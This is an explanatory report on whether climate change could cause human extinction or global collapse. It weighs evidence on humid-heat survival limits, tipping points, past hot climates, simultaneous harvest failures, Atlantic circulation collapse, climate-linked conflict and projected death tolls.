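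Sherwood and Huber calculated how much global warming would push wet-bulb temperatures past 35 °C. In most places, the highest wet-bulb temperature of the year was 26–27 °C, and hardly anywhere did it pass 30 °C. A 5 °C rise in these peaks would take the worst places past 35 °C, and an 8.5 °C rise would take typical places there. In their climate model, the peaks rose by only 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the world. Dividing by 0.75 gives about 7 °C of global warming for the first uninhabitable zones and 11–12 °C for zones that include most of today's population. These figures count warming from the early 2000s. Measured from 1850–1900, they would be nearly a degree higher.

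Later studies found that the deadly heat would begin sooner. Powis, Byrne and colleagues (2023) report in *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* that 21 weather stations have already recorded a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C or more. They also cite projections that parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia would reach that level in some years at 3–4 °C of global warming.

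The 35 °C limit is also generous, because it applies to someone resting in the shade, naked, soaked with water and in a gale. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) instead used a limit measured in the laboratory. When healthy young volunteers did very light activity in humid air, their body temperature began to climb without levelling off at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C. In hot, dry air, this happened at even lower wet-bulb temperatures. In a world 4 °C warmer, people would spend about 190 times as many hours a year above this limit as above 35 °C. About 2.7 billion people would face the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days above it every year.

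The table shows how many hours a year would exceed the laboratory limit in a few cities. A year has 8,760 hours.

| City | 2 °C of warming | 3 °C | 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hudaydah, Yemen | 340 | 1,276 | 2,407 |
| Lahore, Pakistan | 147 | 447 | 1,014 |
| Delhi, India | 39 | 171 | 557 |
| Shanghai, China | 19 | 101 | 328 |
| Lagos, Nigeria | 1 | 12 | 109 |
| New York, United States | 1 | 4 | 23 |

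A person can survive an hour above the limit. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) tested longer exposures on 12 volunteers in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*. They first found the wet-bulb temperature at which each person's body temperature started to climb, about 32.3 °C on average. Each volunteer then spent two separate sessions of up to nine hours in a chamber, one above that point, at about 33.7 °C, and one below it, at about 30.9 °C. At the higher setting, they were on course for heat stroke within 10 hours. At the lower one, their body temperature still rose, but so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day. Night may bring too little relief, though. Sherwood and Huber found that the wet-bulb temperature drops by only 2–3 °C overnight in the most humid heatwaves.

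The exact limit is uncertain in both directions. *HomoTherm* compares four models of human heat exchange, three of which put the limit of survival above 37 °C. But old and sick people die in much milder conditions. Huggel and colleagues point out that wet-bulb temperatures stayed below 28 °C in the deadly heatwaves in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010.

Regions can also remain inhabited after crossing a heat limit. Powis and colleagues found that between 1970 and 2020, 357 weather stations, about 4% of those they examined, had at least one six-hour spell of heat that a healthy body could not have offset without outside cooling. Many were around the Persian Gulf and the Red Sea and on the plains of northern India, where millions of people live. They are used to heat, and some have air conditioning. People elsewhere may be less prepared. The same study projects that at 2 °C of warming, about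 a quarter of European stations would have such a spell more than once a century.

Sherwood and Huber expected air conditioning to remain too expensive for billions of people, and it can't protect crops, most livestock or people who work outdoors. A power cut during a heatwave could cause mass deaths in a city that depends on it. So humid heat could plausibly kill enormous numbers of people at 3 or 4 °C of warming. It is much less likely to kill everyone, because it would have to reach lethal levels in every inhabited region at once, including the coldest.

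### Tipping points and "hothouse Earth"

None of this would be very reassuring if 2 or 3 °C of warming could lead to 10 °C by itself. The idea that warming might sustain itself became famous in 2018, when Will Steffen, Johan Rockström and colleagues published *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*. They proposed that beyond some threshold, perhaps around 2 °C, the Earth's own feedbacks may keep warming it even if people cut their emissions. Thawing permafrost and dying forests would release carbon, and shrinking ice would expose darker ground and water. One change could set off another, which researchers call a tipping cascade, and the planet would end up in a state they named "Hothouse Earth".

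"Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene" (2018) describes a "Hothouse Earth" about 4–5 °C warmer than pre-industrial levels, with seas 10–60 metres higher, reached over centuries or millennia. This is far less extreme than the Venus-like planet the name suggests. It would change every coastline, but the warming would be well below the 11–12 °C at which humid heat would threaten most places where people live now. The paper estimates that, in a world that had warmed by 2 °C, carbon feedbacks would add only about 0.5 °C by 2100.

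David Armstrong McKay and colleagues later went through the evidence for each tipping point separately, in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022). These are their central estimates for four of the best-known ones:

| What tips | Warming at which it tips | Time it takes | Global warming it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | about 10,000 years | 0.13 °C |
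| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | about 2,000 years | 0.05 °C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | about 100 years | 0.1–0.2 °C |
| Northern permafrost (abrupt collapse) | 4 °C | about 50 years | 0.2–0.4 °C |

Together they would add 0.5–0.8 °C, much of it over centuries or longer. A collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation would cool the planet on average, but it could be disastrous for farming.

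The thresholds could turn out to be lower. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs are already passing their threshold, for which its central estimate is 1.2 °C. It also put the threshold for widespread dieback of the Amazon at 1.5–2 °C when deforestation is included. A lower threshold would bring the damage sooner, but it would not increase the extra warming that crossing the threshold causes. Losing the reefs, for example, would be a calamity for the people who fish on them but would hardly change the global temperature.

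Adding up the effects separately could miss interactions between them. Still, to raise warming from 3 °C to 10 °C, any missing feedbacks would have to be about ten times as strong as the four in the table combined. The break-up of stratocumulus clouds is the only specific candidate that strong, and it seems to need far more carbon dioxide than a 3 °C world would have.

### What past hot climates show

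In the early Eocene, around 50 million years ago, the Earth was 10–12 °C warmer than today, according to *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2*, and mammals flourished. This is good evidence that a very hot planet can support large animals.

The Eocene is weaker evidence about whether people could stand heat above the 35 °C limit, because temperatures then may rarely have exceeded it. Sherwood and Huber estimate that the tropics were only 5–6 °C warmer than now, so the year's highest wet-bulb temperature would have been 32–33 °C in most places. The same may be true of even older hot periods. *The body temperature of Tyrannosaurus rex* reports climate simulations in which the wet-bulb temperature never passed 35 °C at the end of the age of dinosaurs. Eocene mammals also had some advantages over us. Some may have had body temperatures near 39 °C, and the main groups of larger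 mammals weighed on average about a tenth as much as their later relatives, which made it easier for them to shed heat.

The Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, is a closer match for what people are doing. A release of roughly 4,000–7,000 billion tonnes of carbon warmed an already hot planet by 5–6 °C. The event isn't one of the five great mass extinctions, and some mammals responded by evolving smaller bodies. But the release took a few thousand years. If it took 3,000, carbon entered the air at 1.3–2.3 billion tonnes a year, and people now emit it about five to eight times as fast. Temperature is rising more than ten times as fast as it did then. Hansen and his colleagues conclude that this speed leaves little opportunity for the evolutionary changes that helped mammals last time.

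The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, was one of five mass extinctions that each wiped out more than 75% of species. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a cascade in which the planet warmed, the oceans turned more acidic and lost oxygen, and methane escaped into the air. Huge lava flows that lasted hundreds of thousands of years probably played a large part. Kemp and colleagues point out that climate change contributed to all five extinctions, and warn that by the end of this century the carbon people release may pass the thresholds that triggered earlier mass extinctions.

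Passing such a threshold wouldn't necessarily cause the extinctions at once, since some earlier ones unfolded over thousands of years. Losing 75% of species also wouldn't mean that humans had a 75% chance of dying out. Species confined to one habitat are especially vulnerable, whereas people live on every continent, eat almost anything, and can adapt by building shelter and storing food rather than by evolving smaller bodies. But people depend on fisheries, pollinating insects and a handful of crops, and we can't tell from the fossil record how well eight billion people would fare if many of those failed within a century or two.

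### Where people could still live

Even in extreme cases, part of the planet would stay cool enough for people. Sherwood and Huber estimated that 10 °C of warming would make nearly half of the habitable land too hot to live on. The safest places would be at high latitudes and high altitudes: northern Canada, Scandinavia and much of Siberia, the far south of South America, New Zealand, and mountain plateaus nearer the equator. Siberian summers would be more oppressive than any in today's tropics but would stay below the 35 °C limit.

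In the most extreme case that anyone has worked out in detail, Hansen and his colleagues simulated a world with the equivalent of eight times the pre-industrial carbon dioxide. It warmed by 16 °C on average and by about 20 °C over land, enough to end grain farming in almost all of today's grain-growing regions. They called the result "practically uninhabitable". But their model warmed very strongly in response to greenhouse gases. If each doubling of carbon dioxide caused 3 °C of warming, the same gases would produce 9 °C. To reach that level, people would also have to burn 5,000–10,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which would take roughly 450–900 years at today's rate.

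According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill both judge the direct risk of human extinction from climate change to be very low. The physical evidence supports them. But people may not be able to feed themselves everywhere they can survive outdoors. Much of the far north has thin soil and months of near-darkness in winter, and thawing permafrost is poor ground for farms and cities. Most of the people who would need to move there live thousands of kilometres away, across national borders, and several of the countries in between have nuclear weapons.

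## Could climate change bring about a global collapse?

Climate change could contribute to a global collapse even if most of the planet stayed cool enough to live in. It might ruin the harvest in several major farming regions at once, or make war more likely between countries that are unstable or have nuclear weapons. There is good evidence that warming makes widespread drought more likely, and that drought somewhat raises the risk of violence in poor and divided countries. There is much less evidence that a food crisis or civil war could then spread until governments failed around the world. A global collapse would leave survivors, so humanity would die out only if further disasters followed.

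### The case for worrying

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues give four reasons to think that climate change could cause a global catastrophe:

- Changes in climate played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies, and large farming societies arose only after the climate became unusually stable about 12,000 years ago.
- Climate change could set off other disasters, such as a war between states or an epidemic.
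- It could strain many systems at the same time, so that failures spread from one to the next, as they did in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.
- It could leave humanity less able to recover from a different catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. They call this a latent risk, one that stays dormant until conditions change.

According to the paper, about 2 billion people could be living in places with a mean annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070. Such places now cover 0.8% of the Earth's land, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast, and have about 30 million inhabitants. The mean includes nights and winters, so 29 °C is very hot. For thousands of years, people have lived most densely where the mean is around 13 °C.

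To get this figure, Kemp and colleagues combined the emissions of SSP3-7.0 with the rapid population growth of SSP3, its matching social scenario. Under those emissions, warming reaches 2.8 °C by about 2070. Current policies would probably bring that much warming only around 2100, and the hottest countries may have fewer people by then than the scenario assumes. The figure therefore describes a worse future than the most likely one, and it counts people exposed to heat rather than deaths.

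They then compared a map of these hot areas with the Fragile States Index, which rates countries by political instability, and marked the capitals of nuclear-armed states. Many of today's fragile states lie in the areas that would become hottest. Kemp and colleagues call the comparison rough, because it combines instability scores from 2021 with heat projected for half a century later. Countries can change a lot in that time. South Korea, for example, was a poor dictatorship in the early 1970s and is now a rich democracy.

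*Climate Endgame* names famine, extreme weather, war and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes as the likely causes of death, but it doesn't trace any one chain of events in detail from a hotter climate to mass death. Researchers have the most evidence for the chains that involve food and war.

### When several harvests fail at once

A small number of farming regions, including the United States, Brazil, Europe, China and India, grow more than half of the world's wheat and maize and almost three-quarters of its soybeans, according to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*. When one region has a bad harvest, others export more and traders draw on stored grain, but this works less well if several regions have bad harvests in the same year.

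Warming makes record-breaking droughts across the world's maize land more likely. *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) uses climate models to study years in which the share of that land in drought would beat the previous record by at least 5%. Under SSP2-4.5, a medium-emissions scenario, it estimates a 52% chance of at least one such year between 2026 and 2099, with individual models ranging from 32% to 80%. If soils were not drying out over the long term, the chance would be about a tenth as large.

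Most of these global droughts happened when several regions had moderately severe droughts in the same year, without an unprecedented drought anywhere. The drying was concentrated in Brazil, Europe and the United States, while Argentina, China and India changed little. Li and colleagues suggest that these last three countries could make up some of the shortfall if they invested in farming and trade.

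Keeping warming low would not remove the danger. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* (Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 climate models. At 2 °C of warming, 10 of them projected more frequent drought in the main farming regions than the average model did at 4 °C. In the worst of the ten, a drought that used to come one year in five came in more than seven years out of ten. Many other models showed hardly any change. The ten pessimistic models may be wrong, and Bevacqua and colleagues say the physics in them needs checking. But if they are right, the world could have serious trouble growing food even at the Paris Agreement's upper limit.

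A drought does not always ruin the harvest, because farmers may irrigate and extra carbon dioxide helps some crops grow. Past losses from bad weather in several regions at once have been fairly small. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated* (Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues, 2023) looked at summers when the jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, bent into large waves that held heat over some regions and rain over others. In years with several such events, wheat and maize yields were typically 2–3% below normal across the regions studied, and up to 7% below normal in the worst-hit region. For one of the two wave patterns studied, crop models driven by climate models showed almost no loss, so standard projections probably underestimate the risk. However, the models do not predict that the waves will get larger.

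Kemp and colleagues quote a much larger effect. They report that the chance of the four most important maize regions losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. But a loss that happens in 86% of years is a permanently smaller harvest rather than a shock. Farmers could see it coming and partly offset it by changing what they grow and where, and people could eat some of the grain that now feeds livestock. The 7% figure is more worrying in one respect, because rare losses catch people unprepared.

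Governments can turn a modest shortfall into a crisis. When grain is scarce, exporters are tempted to ban sales abroad to protect their own citizens. This leaves less for everyone else, so prices rise further and other exporters follow. *Directions for Research on Climate and Conflict* (Mach, Adger and colleagues, 2020) reports that bad weather and export bans caused a spike in world food prices in 2010, which destabilized importing countries in the Middle East and North Africa. *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* describes the food price crisis of 2008 in similar terms and links it to famine in Africa. Both crises were risk cascades, in which one failure sets off the next, but both stopped well short of a global collapse.

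To go further, the crisis would have to damage farming itself. Modern farms depend on industry and trade for fertilizer and other supplies. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* estimates that world maize production would fall by more than 25% if all farms lost half of these supplies, and by nearly 40% if they lost three-quarters. Hunger might bring down governments and trade might break down, which would make the next harvest smaller even in good weather. This loop is the most plausible way for a food crisis to keep growing. Even with three-quarters of the supplies gone, about 60% of the maize would remain, so many people would still eat, though there would be famine on a scale nobody has seen.

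### If the Atlantic circulation collapsed

A disruption of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) could cause a much longer food shock than any drought could. This system of currents carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Warming and meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks.

Scientists agree that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will weaken, but they disagree about whether it will collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts who met in June 2026 disagreed about whether realistic warming could push the AMOC past a tipping point, and even about whether it has weakened since 1850. Direct measurements go back only about 20 years. Some researchers have used statistical early-warning signals to argue that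 a collapse is near, but the experts broadly agreed that these signals are not yet reliable enough to apply to the real ocean.

A chapter from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, puts the threshold at about 4 °C of warming, with a range of 1.4–8 °C, which is too wide to rule out much. There may not be a fixed threshold. Researchers at Utrecht University found that the speed of warming could determine whether the circulation collapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026).

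The same chapter, OECD's *Climate tipping points and their cascading effects*, gives the most alarming estimate for food. If the AMOC collapsed in a world 2.5 °C warmer, the world would lose more than half of the land suitable for wheat and for maize, compared with a world without climate change. Land suitable for rice would increase slightly. Europe would suffer most, with colder winters and drier summers. *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points* adds that summer monsoons would weaken in India and elsewhere in Asia, where billions of people depend on them.

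However, Global Tipping Points (2023) cites a simulation in which a collapse reduced plant growth worldwide by only 5%, with gains in some regions and losses in others. This figure covers all plants and only the effect of the collapse, while the OECD estimate adds 2.5 °C of warming and counts only land that is very well suited to each crop, regardless of where farmers grow these crops today. Neither figure measures how much food the world would lose, since farmers could plant other crops or accept lower yields on poorer land.

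Some of the most dramatic projections are also hard to apply to the real world. In a simulation from *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, Arctic sea ice spread in winter to 50° north, the latitude of the English Channel. The researchers made the circulation collapse by slowly adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. But MacGilchrist and colleagues warn that such experiments work differently from warming caused by carbon dioxide and probably can't show whether a collapse is coming.

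An AMOC collapse could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, since it could disrupt farming on several continents and would take centuries to reverse. It would probably unfold over decades, though, giving governments time to move crops and people if they could still cooperate.

### Climate and war

Researchers have argued about climate and war for years, partly because different methods gave different answers. Mach and 13 colleagues, who had earlier reached conflicting conclusions, used day-long interviews and a two-day discussion to find out what they agreed on. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They considered other causes much more influential, but expected further climate change to increase the risk.

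The usual explanation for why drought leads to violence is economic. When drought destroys farmers' incomes, they give up less by joining an armed group and may earn more there. A government that has lost tax revenue is less able to help, and people who think it favours another ethnic group may turn against it. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence and found growing agreement that drought raises the risk of violence where people depend on farming, lack irrigation or face discrimination. The effect is stronger for riots and fighting between communities than for major civil wars.

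Extreme weather does not always lead to more fighting. A disaster that weakens both sides can reduce it, and good rains can help rebels feed themselves. In Syria, early studies blamed a severe drought for driving farmers into the cities before the civil war began in 2011. Later research challenged this account. Xie and colleagues conclude that low rainfall was one cause among several, and probably not the most important.

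In the global model from *Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning*, stable background conditions contributed more than 96% of the power to predict armed conflict, and unusual temperature and rainfall contributed about 2.5%. These figures don't mean that climate caused 2.5% of wars, but they do suggest that politics and poverty are better predictors than weather of where a war will start.

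A global catastrophe would probably require war between major powers, and there is very little evidence on whether climate change makes such wars more likely. White, Collet and colleagues (2025) report in *Climate, peace, and conflict* that researchers still struggle to show that recent climate change directly and consistently leads to violence, and that the link is especially hard to show for wars between states. This is only mildly reassuring, because wars between states are rare, so there are few to study, and all of them happened in a world much cooler than one with 3 °C of warming.

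Such a war could start between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, have fought several wars and share the rivers of the Indus basin. A severe drought could turn a dispute over water into a military crisis. Kemp and colleagues also mention "warm wars", in which great powers fight over dwindling carbon budgets, the effects of climate change or attempts to cool the planet. In his 2023 chapter, Kemp cites an estimate that a full-scale nuclear war might kill more than five billion people. Smoke from burning cities would darken the sky and cause a nuclear winter, in which crops would fail around the world.

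Nuclear war would be far worse than anything drought could do alone, but its probability depends mostly on things other than climate, such as how many weapons exist, who controls them and whether the two sides are talking. Climate change could still do some of its greatest harm this way if it makes nuclear war even slightly more likely.

### Earlier collapses

Kemp writes that small changes in climate appear to have contributed to the fall of dozens of kingdoms and empires. The end of the Late Bronze Age is a famous but disputed example. Tree rings record a severe drought in Anatolia from 1198 to 1196 BCE, around the time the Hittite empire there fell. Over the same period, raiders attacked settlements around the eastern Mediterranean and the palace societies of Greece collapsed. But according to White and colleagues, few archaeologists now support "climate apocalypse" stories about this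 period. The dates of the climate changes are hard to match to those of the destruction, and many other things were going wrong.

*Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* lists Easter Island and the Maya among societies that collapsed partly for environmental reasons, although it stresses that collapse rarely has a single cause. White and colleagues note that researchers still debate the role of climate in both collapses.

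Historians also tend to look for climate shocks where they already know that something dramatic happened. *Settlement, environment, and climate change in SW Anatolia* lists this bias towards periods of crisis among the field's recurring faults. If ten kingdoms fell during droughts, for example, we can't tell how dangerous drought was without knowing how many other kingdoms survived similar droughts. *Navigating polycrisis* argues that researchers should compare all, or at least many, of the societies that experienced the same change in climate.

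The Maya city-state of Caracol went through two similar droughts. It survived the first with few signs of trouble, but the second coincided with a lasting crisis. Kemp says the main difference seems to be that war and inequality were already tearing the city apart by the second drought. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) found something similar in the southwestern United States in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*. Using eight centuries of annual records of building activity and climate, they found that a loss of resilience came before four of five major social upheavals.

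White and colleagues also report that in Europe and China before industrialization, warfare was more common during cold periods, but the link weakened as states became more capable and farmers grew a wider range of crops. This is more encouraging for a rich modern country than for a fragile state that depends on one or two crops.

Modern society has advantages that the Hittites lacked, including weather forecasts, global trade and fertilizer. But trade also makes everyone depend on the same few suppliers, and most people in a modern city of ten million could not go back to farming nearby, as people could when a Maya city fell. History gives some support to the idea that climate stress can bring down a society that is already in trouble, but it contains no example of a global collapse from which to estimate how likely one is.

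### The exchange with Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie

In their 2022 response to *Climate Endgame*, Burgess and colleagues agreed that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes, but thought these outcomes already got too much attention in science and public debate. They also argued that people will probably be much richer in 2100. Even in SSP3, the scenario with the most pessimistic economic assumptions, income per person more than doubles by the end of the century in most countries. For warming of 2.1–3.5 °C, they cited projected damage of about 2–15% of world output in 2100.

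If income doubled and climate change then took away 15% of that income, people would still be 70% better off than today. This is a strong argument against expecting collapse. Richer countries can also afford irrigation, sea walls and imported food.

Kemp and colleagues replied that relying on projections of likely damage is poor risk management, and that climate policy is more like buying insurance. They have a point, because the scenario assumes that economies keep growing, and the damage estimates assume that markets and governments still function. We therefore can't use those figures to show that markets and governments are unlikely to break down. Similarly, a 1910 forecast of steady growth would have been little help in judging the chance of a world war.

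Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear of catastrophe can lead to cruel or reckless policies. Predictions of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilization in several countries and to China's one-child policy, which they say led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. Sri Lanka's 2021 ban on synthetic fertilizers and pesticides, which the government imposed because it was worried about pollution, contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis.

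Kemp and colleagues answered that studying extreme risks doesn't automatically support dictatorial responses. Research on nuclear winter, for example, strengthened popular and international disarmament efforts. They added that false reassurance can also lead to dangerous policies, and recommended that citizens deliberate democratically about extreme risks. The historical examples are a good reason to be careful about what governments do in the name of preventing catastrophe, but they don't make the catastrophe less likely.

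Two other letters raised different objections. Ilan Kelman pointed to decades of earlier work on disasters. Kemp, Xu and colleagues accepted this in *Reply to Kelman* (2022) but said that little of that work considers human extinction. Bhowmik and colleagues worried that talk of catastrophe would paralyse people, which Kemp, Xu and colleagues disputed in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022).

### Does the 5% calculation work?

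The reply to Burgess and colleagues includes a short calculation. Kemp and colleagues divide climate risk into five layers: how much people emit, how the Earth responds, what damage follows, how fragile societies are and how people react. Suppose that each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and that the layers are independent. The chance that something goes wrong is then

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

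The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. That is hard to believe. Very high emissions would not kill a quarter of humanity if the climate turned out to be insensitive and societies coped well. The result changes enormously if more layers have to fail:

| Layers that must fail | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Any one | about 1 in 20 |
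| At least two | about 1 in 1,000 |
| At least three | about 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion |

Kemp and colleagues also say that the layers aren't really independent, as if this made their estimate cautious. But in their calculation, a tendency for layers to fail together would lower the risk. If all five always failed together, the chance of catastrophe would be 1%, however many failures it required. When catastrophe requires several layers to fail, the same tendency makes it much more likely than the table suggests, since a hotter climate, worse damage and weaker governments could easily occur together.

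The 99% is also only an assumption. The original method gives 0.5% if the figure for each layer is 99.9%, and 23% if it is 95%. So the calculation illustrates how small risks can add up, but it is not evidence that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Even if it were, the 5% would be the chance of a global catastrophe, not of extinction.

### From collapse to extinction

More than eight billion people are alive today. If a nuclear war killed five billion of them, over three billion would be left. If a catastrophe killed 99.9% of humanity, about eight million people would survive, roughly as many as lived on Earth when farming began. For humanity to die out, hunger, disease or heat would have to reach every surviving group, including those on remote islands, and continue until nobody could raise children.

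Kemp's 2023 chapter describes one way climate change might bring about a global collapse, which he calls speculative. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4 °C. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war and the nuclear winter stop the spraying, so once the smoke clears, the planet warms by 4.5 °C within decades. The survivors face depleted fisheries, new diseases and a modified smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory. They can't restart the spraying or rebuild industry, partly because earlier generations have used up the easily reached fossil fuels. Humans eventually die out, the last of them near Dunedin, New Zealand.

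A story with so many steps is very unlikely to come true exactly as told, but it shows what climate change would have to do to bring about a global collapse. The heat gives governments a reason to try a dangerous technology and later makes recovery harder, but it does not kill everyone by itself.

If there had been no spraying, a collapse would limit further warming. Factories and power stations would shut down, emissions would fall sharply, and the temperature would soon stop rising, apart from a jump as the air cleared of sulphur pollution. But if sprayed particles had been offsetting several degrees of warming, that warming would occur within years of the spraying stopping. Researchers call this danger termination shock.

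Survivors might also avoid extinction but never rebuild civilization, which would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's and Ord's sense. They would have little easily extracted coal or oil and would have to farm in a hotter, less familiar climate for many centuries. But they would have scrap metal, books, domesticated crops and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible. Nobody knows whether these advantages would outweigh the obstacles, because no industrial civilization has ever had to start again.

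Kemp criticizes Ord and MacAskill for answering easier questions than whether climate change could lead to extinction. Ord asked whether it could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill whether it could make large-scale farming impossible. Both concluded that it probably could not, but as Kemp says, neither answer settles whether it could lead to extinction. He also argues that no single hazard is an existential risk, since the outcome always depends on how vulnerable people are and how they respond. That seems too sweeping, because a large enough asteroid could kill everyone whatever they did, but his argument fits the evidence on climate change well.

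This is why it makes more sense to think of climate change mainly as an existential risk factor. In simplified form, the risk from a disaster such as nuclear war is

chance of the disaster × chance that humanity never recovers from it.

Climate change could raise both numbers. If it made each 10% higher, the risk would rise by 21%, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. How much that matters depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

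## How many deaths and how much economic loss are projected?

The main published projections of deaths from climate change range from about 250,000 a year in the 2030s and 2040s to about 9 million a year in 2100 if the planet warms by 4.5 °C. For about 3 °C of warming, estimates of lost economic output in 2100 range from 2% to 44%. These projections mostly cover effects that researchers can measure, such as deaths in hot weather, and leave out the wars and failing governments that a global collapse would probably involve. Much larger figures also circulate, including one billion and four billion deaths, but neither of these came from a model of how climate change kills people.

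### Deaths from heat, hunger and disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) added up deaths from four causes in a 2014 assessment. In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler (2021) added deaths from heat and cold to DICE, a widely used model that links the economy to the climate. In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, Carleton, Nath and colleagues (2022) also studied deaths from heat and cold, using records from 40 countries.

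| Estimate | Warming or period | Causes counted | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 2030–2050, medium-high emissions | Child malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea, heat | 250,000 a year |
| Bressler | 2.4 °C in 2100 | Heat and cold | 9 million in total by 2100 |
| Bressler | 4.1 °C in 2100 | Heat and cold | 83 million in total by 2100, when the toll is 4.6 million a year |
| Carleton and colleagues | 4.5 °C in 2100 | Heat and cold | about 9 million a year in 2100 |

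Carleton and colleagues project 73 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people. The last figure applies that rate to their scenario's 2100 population of nearly 13 billion. About 770 people per 100,000 now die each year from all causes, so the extra deaths would add roughly a tenth to today's death rate.

The researchers first estimated how a day's temperature affects the number of deaths. A day that averages more than 35 °C causes about 4 more deaths per million people than a day at 20 °C, and a very cold day causes about 3 more. Both effects are weaker where people are rich or used to such weather, so a hot day kills fewer elderly people in Houston than in Seattle. The researchers then divided the world into 24,378 regions, applied 33 climate simulations and assumed that people would adapt as they have in the past.

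The result depends heavily on people getting richer. If nobody's income grew and nobody adapted, the same warming would cause 221 extra deaths per 100,000 people. Income growth reduces this to 104, and adaptation reduces it further to 73. So the projection assumes economic growth that a global collapse would prevent.

Countries also differ widely from the average. In low-income countries the death rate rises by 107 per 100,000, while in high-income countries it falls by 25, because fewer people die of cold and people spend a lot on protection from heat. The poor, hot countries facing the greatest harm tend to have the worst records of deaths, so the researchers had to extrapolate to many of them from data on other places. If lower emissions limit warming to 2.4 °C, the total harm, including the cost of adapting, is 84% smaller.

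Bressler surveyed 100 studies and built a curve from the few that came closest to covering the whole world and allowing for adaptation. One of those few was an early version of the work by Carleton and colleagues, so the two estimates are not independent. On his curve, deaths stay at around 100,000 a year until warming reaches 2 °C, then climb to more than 4 million a year at 4 °C. The uncertainty is so large that at the low end of his range, emitting more carbon dioxide saves lives, which is possible because milder winters prevent some deaths.

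Bressler says he left out infectious disease, war, food supply and flooding because he found too few usable projections for them. The WHO included some disease and hunger, but not war, river floods or the effects of economic damage. Including most of what they left out would raise the totals, but nobody knows by how much. War and large-scale famine are the least predictable of these and could also be the deadliest.

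Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report*, by 146 experts who track 54 indicators of climate and health, finds that many health effects of climate change have accelerated over the past decade. The experts want governments to treat it as a global health emergency. Their indicators mainly measure harm that has already happened. For example, the 2025 edition estimated that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. That estimate is not directly comparable with the figures in the table, because it includes heat deaths that would have happened without climate change.

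### Where the billion deaths come from

Richard Parncutt, who works at a centre for musicology at the University of Graz, proposed the "1,000-tonne rule", by which burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon causes one future death. Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, reached it as follows:

1. Burning about a trillion tonnes of carbon in total would warm the planet by 2 °C.
2. The world's population will peak at about 10 billion.
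3. Warming of 2 °C will cause the premature death of about 10% of that number, or a billion people, over one to two centuries.
4. A trillion tonnes divided by a billion deaths is 1,000 tonnes per death.

The estimate depends on the third step, which Parncutt acknowledges is a guess. He calls his method "top-down", meaning that he starts with a guess and refines it against many kinds of evidence, instead of adding up deaths from separate causes. He puts the likely range at 300 million to 3 billion deaths and describes the prediction as valid but unreliable.

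The claim became famous when Pearce and Parncutt (2023) repeated the division in *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*. In *A billion deaths from global warming?*, Parncutt (2023) counted more than 180 news reports about it within a month. There is no scientific consensus on the 1000-ton rule, although Joshua Pearce, an engineering professor at Western University in Canada, spoke of "the scientific consensus of the 1000-ton rule" in an article by Western News (2023), the university's news service. Pearce has also said that the true number could be ten times higher or lower, or anywhere from 100 million to 10 billion deaths.

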